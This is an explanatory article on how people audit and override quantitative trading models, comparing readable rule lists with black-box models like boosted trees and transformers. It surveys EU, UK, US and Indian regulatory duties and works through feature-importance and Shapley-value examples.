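# Human oversight of quantitative trading models: auditing and overriding readable rules and black-box models

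## Trading models and the people who oversee them

Quantitative trading is the buying and selling of securities based on the output of mathematical models, with little or no human judgement on each trade. Banks, hedge funds and asset managers that use these models appoint overseers to approve a model before it trades, find out why it lost money, and step in when it goes wrong. How hard this work is depends partly on the model's form. Some models consist of explicit rules or short formulas that a person can read one by one. Others are black boxes, whose calculations a person can run but cannot usefully read.

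Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), from Morgan Stanley and three American universities, argue in *SHARP* that this difference in form matters a great deal to the overseer. Their examples of black boxes are a gradient-boosted tree model with 200 input features and a transformer trained on order-book data, both explained below. They write that such a model "offers limited surface area for a human to understand why" it took a position, and that overriding one component without retraining (fitting the model's parameters to data again) is harder still. Their own system, also called SHARP, keeps its trading policy in a numbered list of condition-action rules, which they call a rubric. A practitioner can read the rubric before deployment, accept some rules and override others without changing the language model that applies them or rerunning the optimisation that produced them.

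That is two claims, one about understanding and one about control, and Chen and colleagues support both by argument. Their experiments measure returns, drawdowns (falls from peak to trough) and Sharpe ratios (average return divided by its volatility), and don't involve risk managers or compliance officers. Not everyone in the industry agrees that overseers should put their effort into reading a model's logic. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a UK industry body that writes standards for wholesale markets, recommends more attention to a model's outputs and to independent controls, because explanations of complex models have practical limits.

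### From data to order

Alpha is an asset's return in excess of the market's, and an alpha model scores assets by the return it predicts for them. Scoring is only one stage of trading. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Deep Learning to LLMs*, divide the process into data processing, prediction, portfolio optimisation and order execution, with a monitoring module that feeds results back to the earlier stages.

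A simulated trade from SHARP's logs, dated 16 May 2025, shows the path in its simplest form. The data were news articles, recent prices and some market-wide indicators. Nvidia's shares had risen 16.1% in five days, and a headline attributed the chipmaker's gains to trade news. A signal is any input or component that contributes to a score, and the main signal here was the language model's assessment of the news. Signals can also come from other models. FMSB's *Statement of Good Practice for the application of a model risk management* (2024) calls these "feeder models" and advises firms to keep a map of which models are used in which trading algorithms.

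From these data the language model predicted a return of +5.0% for Nvidia, with a confidence of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. SHARP multiplies the two numbers:

score = predicted return × confidence = 5.0% × 0.75 = 3.75%

Ordinary code then ranked 16 technology stocks by score. It bought the top five in equal amounts and sold the bottom five short, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if the price falls. Nvidia was in the top five, and the code bought it with a market-on-open order, which executes at the opening price of the next session. Nvidia lost 2.8% and the portfolio lost 2.31%. Since each stock makes up a fifth of its side of the portfolio, Nvidia accounts for 0.56 percentage points of the portfolio's loss, or about a quarter. The other nine positions and the trading costs account for the rest.

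Even in this bare version, Nvidia's position depended on the other stocks' scores as well as its own. The portfolio held Nvidia because no more than four others scored higher, and it would have held five stocks that day however poor all the scores were. In a working firm, more steps come between score and position. Portfolio optimisation weighs predicted return against risk and obeys limits, for instance on volatility or concentration. Execution software splits a large order into small ones, because a large order moves the price against the buyer. Automatic checks on price, size and total position are then applied before an order reaches the exchange. An overseer who asks "why do we own this?" may find the answer at any of these steps, and not necessarily in the alpha model.

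*QuantBench* (2025), a benchmark of AI methods for investment, includes end-to-end models that turn input features directly into positions. These models produce no intermediate score, so a person overseeing them cannot compare a prediction with what later happened.

### How three kinds of model compute a score

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number. For example, one branch might predict +0.3% if the stock's twelve-month return is above 10% and its recent volatility is below some threshold. Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many such trees, often hundreds. The stock-ranking model in *When Alpha Breaks* (2026) is a compact example with seven inputs: returns over one, three and twelve months, volatility over 20 and 60 days, a measure of trading volume, and the stock's current rank among its peers. It predicts the stock's return in excess of QQQ, a fund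 that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index.

Training builds the trees one after another. The software fits a tree to past returns, computes the error that remains on each observation, and fits the next tree to those errors. *ACE-Trader* (2026), which uses two common boosting programs as baselines, describes one of them in just these terms, as an additive set of trees in which each corrects the existing ones. In symbols, the model after *m* trees is

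$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\, h_m(x),$$

where *x* is the list of inputs, *h* is the new tree and *η* is a small number that keeps any one tree from counting too much. Suppose a stock returned 2.0% and the trees so far predict 0.5%. The next tree then has 1.5% as its target for that stock.

A single tree is easy to read, but the sum of many trees is hard to interpret. The same input appears in many trees, with different thresholds and alongside different inputs, and a late tree describes only the errors of the earlier trees, so it can't be read on its own as a view about the market. Review also gets much harder with more inputs. A reviewer checking how each pair of inputs combines would have 21 pairs to check in the seven-input model and 19,900 in a model with 200 inputs.

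A transformer is a neural network that weighs the parts of a sequence against each other. In this setting the sequence comes from the order book, the list of resting buy and sell orders at each price on an exchange. Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Event History Over Scale*, built an unusually small one. Its input is the last 128 events in the book, each a new order, a cancellation or an execution. Seven fields describe each event:

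- its type
- whether it was on the buy or the sell side
- its distance from the best price
- its size
- the time elapsed
- the immediate change in the mid-price (halfway between the best bid and the best offer)
- whether it occurred at the best price

The network turns each event into a short list of numbers. It then replaces each list with a weighted mixture of the lists for that event and all earlier ones, using weights it recalculates from the events each time. After two rounds, a final layer combines the newest event's list with the average of all the lists and classifies the coming price move as up, flat or down. A trading system would have to convert the result into a score, for example by subtracting the probability of "down" from the probability of "up".

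This network has 7,203 parameters, few enough to print on a handful of pages, while other models of order flow have hundreds of millions. A printout would not help a risk manager much, because no single parameter corresponds to anything a trader would recognise, such as a large seller working through an order. A transformer can therefore be opaque even when it is small. The forecasts also come too fast for anyone to review one at a time. In the Apple share data a new decision point arrives every 0.045 seconds on average, or about 22 times a second, and each forecast takes about half a millisecond on one processor thread.

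A rule-based model computes its score from conditions and actions, or from short formulas. A compliance officer with no training in statistics can follow how one of SHARP's starting rules changes a score. The rule cuts all bullish return estimates by 30% if the VIX, an index of US stock market volatility implied by option prices, is above 25. If the rule had applied to Nvidia, the prediction would have dropped from 5.0% to 3.5% and the score from 3.75% to about 2.6%.

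It is less obvious what the rule does to the portfolio, and the answer turns out to be nothing. The VIX is the same number for every stock on a given day, so the rule multiplies every positive score by 0.7 and leaves the negative ones alone. The order of the stocks does not change. The top five remain the top five, in equal amounts, and the bottom five stay where they were. A risk manager who read the rule as a brake on buying in a nervous market would understand the sentence and be wrong about the model. (In a portfolio that sized its positions by score, the same rule would act as a brake.)

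SHARP's rules are readable, but the language model that applies them is a black box. The model applies the rules as it reads the news and reports which ones it used, whereas a conventional program can apply a list of rules exactly and log each one that fires. Chen and colleagues call SHARP's record self-reported, as distinct from a deterministic trace.

### Who does the overseeing

The portfolio manager answers for the model's profits and losses and is usually the person best placed to turn it off. In bank risk management, this role belongs to the "first line", the people who own a risk. The portfolio manager needs to know why the model holds its current positions and has to decide whether to let it continue. The CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) describes what different users need from an explanation. For traders and portfolio managers, this is a quick visual account of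 why exposures have shifted.

An independent risk manager, in the "second line", wants to know what the firm is exposed to, such as how much a portfolio would lose if interest rates jumped or every technology stock fell together. On the CFA Institute's list, the methods for risk teams are scenario analysis and stress tests. Both only require running the model on hypothetical market conditions, which is possible even with a black box.

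The model validator judges whether the model is sound. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the job as "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Validation normally comes before first use and covers the model's design and assumptions as well as its results. Of all the overseers, the validator has the most obvious use for a model that a person can read. However, the guidance allows substitutes for examining a model's theory, and describes interpretability measures and comparison with other models as more practical for some models.

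The compliance officer asks whether the trading is lawful, for instance whether a pattern of orders and cancellations misleads other traders. This work depends heavily on records, and the CFA Institute's compliance entry lists traceable documentation, logs of who was accountable, and fairness metrics.

These people can do little if it is unclear who may stop the model. For trading agents that act with little human input, FMSB wants a named owner of the code and a separate business owner who oversees the agent's use and risk. In *SS5/18*, its statement on algorithmic trading, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) similarly expects a firm to set out the responsibilities of those who own its algorithms and those who own its risk controls.

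### Evaluating, diagnosing and overriding

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when action is needed to reduce risk, and they add that intervention requires both understanding and control. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) is more specific. An effective overseer needs epistemic access (knowing that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it), causal power (having an action available that would avert the risk), self-control (being able to actually perform that action) and the right intentions.

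Firms can know that a model has weaknesses and still fail to fix them. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, employees of the quantitative investment firm Two Sigma had recognised weaknesses in some of its models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. Readable models might have made the weaknesses easier to find, but the delay came after staff had found them. The SEC also said that an employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts affected and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

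Overseeing a trading model involves three distinct tasks: evaluation, diagnosis and override. Evaluation comes before use and covers everything the model might do, including in market conditions it has not yet encountered. Diagnosis comes after a loss and concerns one episode. Its aim is to find which part of the model, or of the pipeline around it, produced the position from that day's inputs. An override changes what the model will do next, and the person making it needs to know how the change will affect everything left in place. Chen and colleagues write that overseers must evaluate behaviour, diagnose failures and intervene, and they offer the rubric as an aid to each task. However, the tasks place different demands on a model, so a model that suits one may be poorly suited to another.

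Boosted trees are hard to evaluate by reading, but they are easier to investigate after a loss if the firm has kept the inputs and the version of the model. An investigator can reproduce the score from the same inputs, then alter one input at a time to see how the score changes. SHARP's rubric is far easier to read in advance, but its record of a given day may not show which rules the language model applied. For example, the starting rubric includes a rule that cuts a signal by 70% when the stock has already moved more than 3% in the direction of the news over five days. In one Nvidia trade, the stock had moved 16.1%, but the log lists two other rules and omits this one. An investigator can't tell from the log whether the language model failed to apply the rule or applied it without reporting it.

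A portfolio manager can override SHARP by striking out a line of its rubric, which takes seconds and doesn't require rerunning the optimisation, a convenience that Chen and colleagues point to. During optimisation, however, SHARP accepts a changed rubric only after a backtest on a month of data that it did not use to propose the change. A manual edit skips that test unless someone chooses to run it.

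## What regulators expect an overseer to understand and control

The law partly determines whether a firm may skip that test. In the European Union, a firm that changes one of a trading model's decision rules may have to test, approve and record the change, even if it doesn't retrain the model. Regulators in the UK, the United States and India have also set out what they expect of the people who oversee trading models. They are far more specific about control than about understanding, and none of them requires a firm to use a model that a person can read.

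### The EU's binding rules

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines trading as algorithmic if a computer automatically determines any of an order's parameters, such as its price, timing or size. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation of 19.7.2016 supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2016), usually called RTS 6, sets out the detailed duties. After leaving the EU, the UK kept the same text under its official title, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

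These rules can cover an alpha model even though it produces scores and not orders. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, includes quantitative and machine-learning models that play no part in execution but influence the algorithms that do. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is excluded, provided the execution isn't algorithmic either. A firm trading SHARP's portfolio in the EU would therefore be trading algorithmically, because code decides which stocks to buy and how much of each. This would be true even if a trader had to approve each order before it went out.

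RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms operate and to be in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge. Risk and compliance staff also need enough skill to follow up automatic alerts, and enough authority to challenge traders when trading looks disorderly or abusive. The Commission goes further in the preamble, where it writes that a firm's regular self-assessment should give it a "full understanding" of its algorithms, including those bought from someone else. But a preamble explains a regulation's purpose and doesn't create duties.

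A compliance officer responsible for the boosted-tree model with 200 inputs could probably meet the general standard by knowing what the inputs are, what the model predicts, how its scores become orders, when the firm retrains it and how it behaved in tests. She would not have to follow a score through hundreds of trees, as long as she could call someone who knows the system in detail.

The testing duties are more exact. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must have a method for ensuring that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", does not contribute to disorderly trading, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off. It must test the algorithm away from its live systems, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the release. Algorithms whose orders people execute by hand are exempt from most of these duties. The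 tests all check behaviour, so a firm can run them on a black box. However, nobody can recognise unintended behaviour without a statement of what the developers intended. The rules in a rule-based model supply part of that statement, but someone has to write it separately for a black box.

The firm must also assess itself once a year. Its risk managers review the algorithms, their governance and the firm's plans for operating in an emergency, then write a validation report. Internal auditors check the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies it identifies. The assessment includes a stress test, in which the systems must handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

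Finally, RTS 6 requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately. For this purpose, it also requires the firm to be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. In the example from SHARP's logs, a firm would need to know that SHARP placed the order for Nvidia shares, but RTS 6 does not require it to know which rule or signal within SHARP led to the order.

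### ESMA on explaining AI

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 deals specifically with AI, but ESMA's briefing, published on 26 February 2026, has a short section on how the existing duties apply to it. ESMA writes that national regulators should check how firms take their use of AI into account in the annual self-assessment. It also discusses the duty of general understanding and concludes that trading systems and algorithms "should be explainable". It makes the firm responsible for being able to explain adequately how AI affects its algorithms' decisions.

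The inference is reasonable, since compliance staff can hardly understand an algorithm that nobody can explain to them. If the underlying duty is to understand the algorithm in general terms, a general explanation should satisfy it. ESMA does not define "explainable", recommend a method or say whether a firm must be able to account for a single trade. A lenient supervisor might accept a description of what the AI component predicts and how that prediction affects the order, while a stricter one might ask why the firm held Nvidia on a particular day. SHARP would do well on the first request because anyone can read the rubric, but it would be weaker on the second because its record of which rules the language model used is only self-reported.

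ESMA is firmer about control. It writes that algorithms "must be testable and controllable" and attributes this requirement to the binding rules. When firms set automatic limits on orders, ESMA also asks them to consider the full range of signals their systems might act on, including signals from neural networks and generative AI. Such limits let a firm restrict the orders that follow from a network's extreme score without knowing why the network produced it.

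The briefing is non-binding, and firms don't have to justify departing from it. But the law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. That seems sensible, since the national regulators who enforce RTS 6 will use it.

### When an edit counts as a material change

Firms must test an algorithm again after each material change or substantial update. ESMA defines this as any modification that "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of the algorithm, system or strategy. It gives six groups of examples for which firms should consider retesting as a matter of good practice:

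- **Decision rules:** altering how the algorithm determines price, timing or quantity
- **Execution:** modifying order types, the way the algorithm splits orders, or routing
- **Scope:** using the algorithm for new instruments, trading venues or asset classes
- **Risk controls:** changing thresholds, alert triggers or the logic of the kill switch
- **External dependencies:** replacing outside providers or data feeds, or changing trading systems or access arrangements
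- **Adaptive capabilities:** retraining or modifying machine-learning components

The list is not exhaustive, and the wording about retesting is softer than the general duty to test. Under RTS 6, a firm must keep records of each material change to its trading software, showing when it was made, who made it, who approved it and what it consisted of. A designated person must review each material change before it goes live, in as much depth as the size of the change warrants. The firm must also tell the traders in charge, the compliance function and the risk managers about any change in how its systems work.

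ESMA's list includes both altering the decision rules, as a portfolio manager does by striking out a rule, and retraining a machine-learning component, as a developer does by refitting the boosted trees. Chen and colleagues argue that a practitioner can override part of the rubric without rerunning the optimisation. This saves computing time, but in the EU the change may still need to be tested, approved and recorded.

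Even an edit that looks harmless may count as material, because ESMA's criterion is whether a change *may* alter behaviour. SHARP's rule about the VIX has no effect on the portfolio's positions, as the previous section showed. But deleting it would change the text that the language model reads when it applies the other rules, so a portfolio manager can't rule out a side effect without testing for it.

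Conversely, if the supplier of the language model releases a new version, the scores may change even though the wording of the rubric does not. A firm that checked only its readable rules for changes would miss this, although replacing an outside component is the kind of event ESMA lists under external dependencies.

ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A boosted-tree model that a firm refits every month could change only slightly each time but substantially over a year. A rubric that people edit one line at a time carries the same risk, but a reviewer can compare January's rubric with December's and see every line that differs. For the trees, the reviewer would have to run both versions on the same data and compare the scores.

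### What the UK regulator found in practice

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises Britain's financial markets, has checked how firms carry out these duties. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, requested data and met with the firms.

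All ten firms had adequate automatic controls on orders before they reached the market, but technical understanding varied more. Compliance staff at some firms had very strong technical knowledge and challenged the developers on how an algorithm would behave, while at others weaker knowledge limited their ability to challenge trading behaviour. Some firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers lacked a good technical understanding of how the suppliers had developed them.

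The FCA did not compare types of model, so its review cannot show whether readable rules would have closed these gaps. They might have helped a compliance officer who struggled with the statistics. But some compliance staff also had a weak understanding of how the order controls worked, and a readable alpha model would not have helped with that.

Several of the better practices would help with either kind of model. Many firms kept an inventory with a plain description of each algorithm's intended behaviour, which a tester needs to recognise unintended behaviour. Most had documented what they counted as a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and some looked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Checking for misclassified changes would be useful for rubric edits, which are easy to make and to think of as trivial.

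The review created no new requirements, but the FCA followed it up by using attestations (formal statements of compliance) with two of the firms. It confirmed this in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request.

### American guidance for banks

In the United States, the main guidance on validating models comes from bank regulators. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued SR 26-2, which the previous section quoted on effective challenge, to replace SR 11-7 from 2011. Effective challenge now applies from a model's development through to its monitoring in use, and the agencies judge a validation by its rigour rather than by the validators' place in the organisation.

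A validator first has to assess a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design makes sense for its purpose. This covers the modelling choices, assumptions, data and qualitative judgements, along with evidence from the developers' own tests. For the seven-input stock-ranking model, a validator might ask why the developers chose those inputs, why they measured returns against QQQ, and whether the training period included a market crash. These questions are about the developers' choices, so a validator can pursue them without reading the model's trees.

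Where a model's theory is hard to examine, the validator can instead use interpretability measures and benchmarking against other models. Interpretability measures are statistics that summarise how the inputs affect the output, for instance by ranking the inputs by influence. The validator then compares the model's predictions with what happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis.

If a model stops performing as expected, the bank may redevelop it, adjust it or apply an overlay, which is a correction staff make to the model's output without changing the model itself. For example, a bank that thought its model was too optimistic about technology stocks could subtract one percentage point from each of its predictions for them. Staff can do this to a transformer as easily as to a list of rules, so the agencies plainly don't think a model must be readable for staff to intervene without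 retraining it. But an overlay adjusts the total output, so it can't remove the effect of one bad signal unless someone can calculate what that signal contributed.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and failing to follow it will not in itself bring supervisory criticism. The agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with unusually complex models may also need it. Because the guidance is for banks, it does not cover independent hedge funds such as Two Sigma.

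### Which trading models the guidance covers

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Boosted trees clearly qualify. So does the small order-book transformer described in the previous section, because the agencies include AI that is neither generative nor agentic. The transformer belongs to the same family of networks as large language models, but it only classifies price moves. It would be less clear whether the guidance covers a transformer that generated synthetic order sequences.

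A bank can't assume that its coded trading rules are exempt just because they are rules. The definition leaves out deterministic rule-based software only where "no statistical, economic, or financial theories" underlie its design or use. A program that rejects any order for more than a million shares would probably be left out. A rule that buys stocks whose twelve-month return is above 10% would not, because it depends on the financial theory that price trends persist. That alone doesn't make it a model, since the definition also requires a complex method and a quantitative estimate, and a single threshold is hardly complex. Several dozen such rules that together predict a return for each stock fit the definition much better.

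SHARP's rubric contains rules of this sort, such as the one that discounts news after the price has already moved. But a language model applies them, and the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", leaving each bank to determine suitable controls through its own risk management. As a result, banks have official advice on how to validate boosted trees, which are hard to read, but not a system like SHARP, whose rubric is readable. If a programmer rewrote the rubric's numerical rules as ordinary code, that version could well fall within the guidance.

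### Limits at the broker

A hedge fund's orders usually reach American exchanges through a broker, which has its own binding duties. The SEC adopted its market access rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule (*Market Access Rule 15c3-5*) requires a broker to set credit or capital thresholds in advance and reject orders that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders that look like errors because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others.

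These controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception that lets it assign certain regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker. The broker reviews its system at least once a year, and its chief executive certifies that it complies.

A broker can do all this without knowing whether a transformer or a list of rules produced an order, but it does need to understand its own controls. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, lists recent failings, including firms that relied on outside suppliers' tools to apply their financial controls without understanding how the tools worked.

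### India's white boxes and black boxes

India's securities regulator, SEBI, goes further than the others in making a firm's duties depend on whether users can follow an algorithm's logic. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (SEBI, 2025) is a framework for algorithms that private investors use through their stockbrokers. It was due to start in August 2025, but SEBI postponed it once and then set 1 April 2026 as the date it applies to all brokers (SEBI, 2025).

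A white-box algorithm has logic that the provider discloses and the user can understand and replicate. A black-box algorithm has workings the user cannot see, or logic the user does not know and cannot replicate. The provider of a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on the algorithm and confirm to the exchanges that the report exists. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again and write a new report.

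SEBI's test depends partly on disclosure, so a provider who sells a three-line momentum strategy without revealing it is selling a black box, even though its own staff can easily read the strategy. Boosted trees and SHARP are harder to classify. A provider could publish every tree, which would let users replicate the scores, but few users could understand the trees. SHARP's rubric is easy to disclose, but users could not see how the language model uses it to produce a score.

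Readability has a practical benefit here, since the provider of a white box avoids the analyst registration and the research reports. But a broker still needs the exchange's permission for every algorithm it offers, white box or black, and must seek approval for any change to one. The exchanges also keep a kill switch for each algorithm.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act separately requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, but trading systems are not currently in that category. ESMA confirms this in its briefing and adds that the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. The list's financial entries are assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. According to the law firm Skadden, in *AI Act Update* (2026),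 the draft guidelines also treat stock trading as outside "essential" financial services.

Even for the listed uses, the duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 extended the deadlines, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* by SCL, a society for technology law. An AI trading system that interacts directly with members of the public may still have to meet the Act's lighter transparency duties.

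### Readable or controllable

The table sets out the main duties and what each requires of the model.

| Duty | Text | Must the model be readable, or only controllable? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff understand in general how the algorithms operate | RTS 6, Article 2 (binding) | Not readable; a general explanation can be enough |
| The firm can explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions | ESMA briefing (non-binding) | Explainable, to a standard ESMA does not define |
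| Test and authorise before deployment and after substantial updates; record material changes | RTS 6, Article 5 (binding) | Only controllable |
| Consider retesting after altering decision rules or retraining | ESMA briefing (non-binding) | Only controllable |
| Assess and validate all algorithms every year | RTS 6, Article 9 (binding) | Only controllable, though the preamble speaks of full understanding |
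| Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | RTS 6, Article 12 (binding) | Only controllable |
| Assess conceptual soundness | Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 (not enforceable) | Not readable; interpretability measures or benchmarking may serve instead |
| Reject orders that exceed pre-set limits or look erroneous | SEC rule 15c3-5 (binding) | Only controllable |
| Register as a research analyst and keep a report on each black box | SEBI framework (binding, retail algorithms) | Not readable, but a black box brings extra duties |

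## Reviewing a black-box trading model before approval

A validator who cannot read a black-box model can still test it by giving it any inputs, real or invented, and seeing what scores it computes. Most tools for reviewing such models rely on this. Their results are called post-hoc explanations because they describe a model after its developers have fitted it. By contrast, the CFA Institute regards decision trees and lists of rules as having built-in explanations.

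The tools are easiest to judge on a model that needs no explaining. Suppose a single decision tree predicts a stock's excess return over the next month from its momentum (its past return) and its volatility. The predictions are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point:

- **High momentum and low volatility:** +60
- **High momentum and high volatility:** −20
- **Low momentum, whatever the volatility:** +10

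In this invented market, 40% of stocks have high momentum and low volatility, and another 40% have low momentum and high volatility. Stocks that are high on both make up 10%, as do stocks that are low on both. The average prediction is therefore

0.4 × 60 + 0.1 × (−20) + 0.5 × 10 = 27 basis points.

Anyone can see what this tree does, and so can check whether a tool describes it well.

### Which inputs matter, and in what direction

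Reviewers often start with feature importance, a ranking of the inputs by influence. Boosting software can rank inputs by gain, the total reduction in training error from the splits on each input. Gain has no sign, so it cannot show whether high volatility raises or lowers a score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, notes that gain also lacks "consistency", which means that an input's importance can fall when the model changes to rely on it more.

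A reviewer can measure an input's importance in several ways. One is permutation importance, which means shuffling the input's values among the stocks and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Another is to remove the input, refit the model and compare the results. A third is to average the size of the input's Shapley values, explained below. *qshap* (2026), a paper on boosted trees, points out that these methods measure different things.

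In *Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets*, Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show that two ways of measuring the importance of a model's inputs can give different rankings. They trained boosted trees on 13 inputs for 3,632 Chinese stocks, sorted the inputs into seven groups, and ranked the groups by Shapley values and by how much performance fell when they removed a group and refitted the model. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.54, though a correlation across seven groups is imprecise. Three momentum inputs together had the largest Shapley share, about 27%, but removing them reduced performance less than removing company size, profitability or share turnover (how much of a company's stock changes hands).

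Han and colleagues' explanation is that the model uses momentum and turnover heavily but can partly replace them with related inputs, while it has no substitute for size. A risk manager can therefore use the Shapley ranking to see what drives today's scores and the removal ranking to judge the effect of losing a data feed.

Reviewers can also check the direction of an input's effect. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), which applies tree models to order-book data, recommends looking for a single dominant input and for effects that change sign between parts of the data. In the Chinese study, high turnover raised predictions, although Han and colleagues cite earlier research in which high turnover preceded lower returns. A reviewer would want the developers to explain this difference before approving the model.

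Even a correct ranking of inputs by influence does not show which ones make money. In *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026) traced each input's influence from portfolio weights to returns and trading costs. Some short-horizon signals had little influence on the weights but caused a lot of trading, so an input could improve returns before costs but reduce them after costs.

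Partial dependence plots show the direction and size of an input's average effect. The reviewer sets one input to the same value for every stock, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. In the example tree, setting every stock's momentum to high gives an average of 20 basis points, since half of all stocks have low volatility (+60) and half have high volatility (−20). Setting it to low gives 10. The plot would show high momentum adding 10 basis points, which is not true of any stock, because high momentum adds 50 if volatility is low and subtracts 30 if volatility is high.

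A reviewer can avoid this by drawing a separate line for each stock. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, mentions these plots as a way to reveal interactions that the average can obscure. The two lines in the example would slope in opposite directions, immediately showing the reviewer that momentum's effect depends on something else. Finding out what it depends on is harder in a model with 200 inputs.

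### Dividing one prediction with Shapley values

Shapley values divide a single prediction among the inputs. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. In a trading model, the inputs are the members, and the winnings are the gap between a stock's prediction and the average prediction. For a stock with high momentum and low volatility, the prediction is 60 basis points and the average is 27, so the gap is 33 basis points.

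The calculation reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. Since the result depends on the order, it takes the average over all possible orders. The Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where *N* is the set of all *n* inputs and *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs there are only two orders, and momentum's value is

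$$\varphi_{\text{mom}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\text{mom}) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\text{mom, vol}) - v(\text{vol})].$$

The expected prediction is the average, 27, when neither input is known and 60 when both are. The remaining two terms depend on which of two standard methods the reviewer uses to fill in the missing input.

The reviewer can average the missing input over all stocks, as if momentum and volatility were independent. Half of all stocks have low volatility and half have high momentum, so

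- *v*(mom) = 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−20) = 20
- *v*(vol) = 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35
- momentum's Shapley value = ½ (20 − 27) + ½ (60 − 35) = **9**

Or the reviewer can average only over stocks that share the known value. Of the stocks with high momentum, 80% have low volatility, and of the stocks with low volatility, 80% have high momentum. This gives

- *v*(mom) = 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (−20) = 44
- *v*(vol) = 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50
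- momentum's Shapley value = ½ (44 − 27) + ½ (60 − 50) = **13.5**

Each answer is correct under its own definition. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes independent averaging as "true to the model" and conditional averaging as "true to the data". Independent averaging gives a lot of weight to rare combinations of inputs, such as high momentum with high volatility. Conditional averaging can give credit to an input that the model does not use if that input is correlated with one it does use, which matters more in an audit. A validator who wants to know whether a model relies on a prohibited data source should therefore use independent averaging.

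Boosted trees usually need a special algorithm, because the number of subsets *S* doubles with each extra input. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to speed up the calculation. Its "interventional" version averages over the missing inputs independently of the known ones. Its "path-dependent" version is meant to approximate conditional averaging, using the share of training data that went down each branch. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the path-dependent version as biased.

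The bias can be large. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) constructed two trees that compute the same function, but path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks their inputs differently. The same thing happens in the momentum example, where the tree splits on momentum first but one that splits on volatility first can make identical predictions for every stock. The table shows how each method divides the 33 basis points.

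| Method | Momentum | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Independent averaging | 9 | 24 |
| Conditional averaging | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree splits on momentum first | 21 | 12 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree splits on volatility first | 1.5 | 31.5 |

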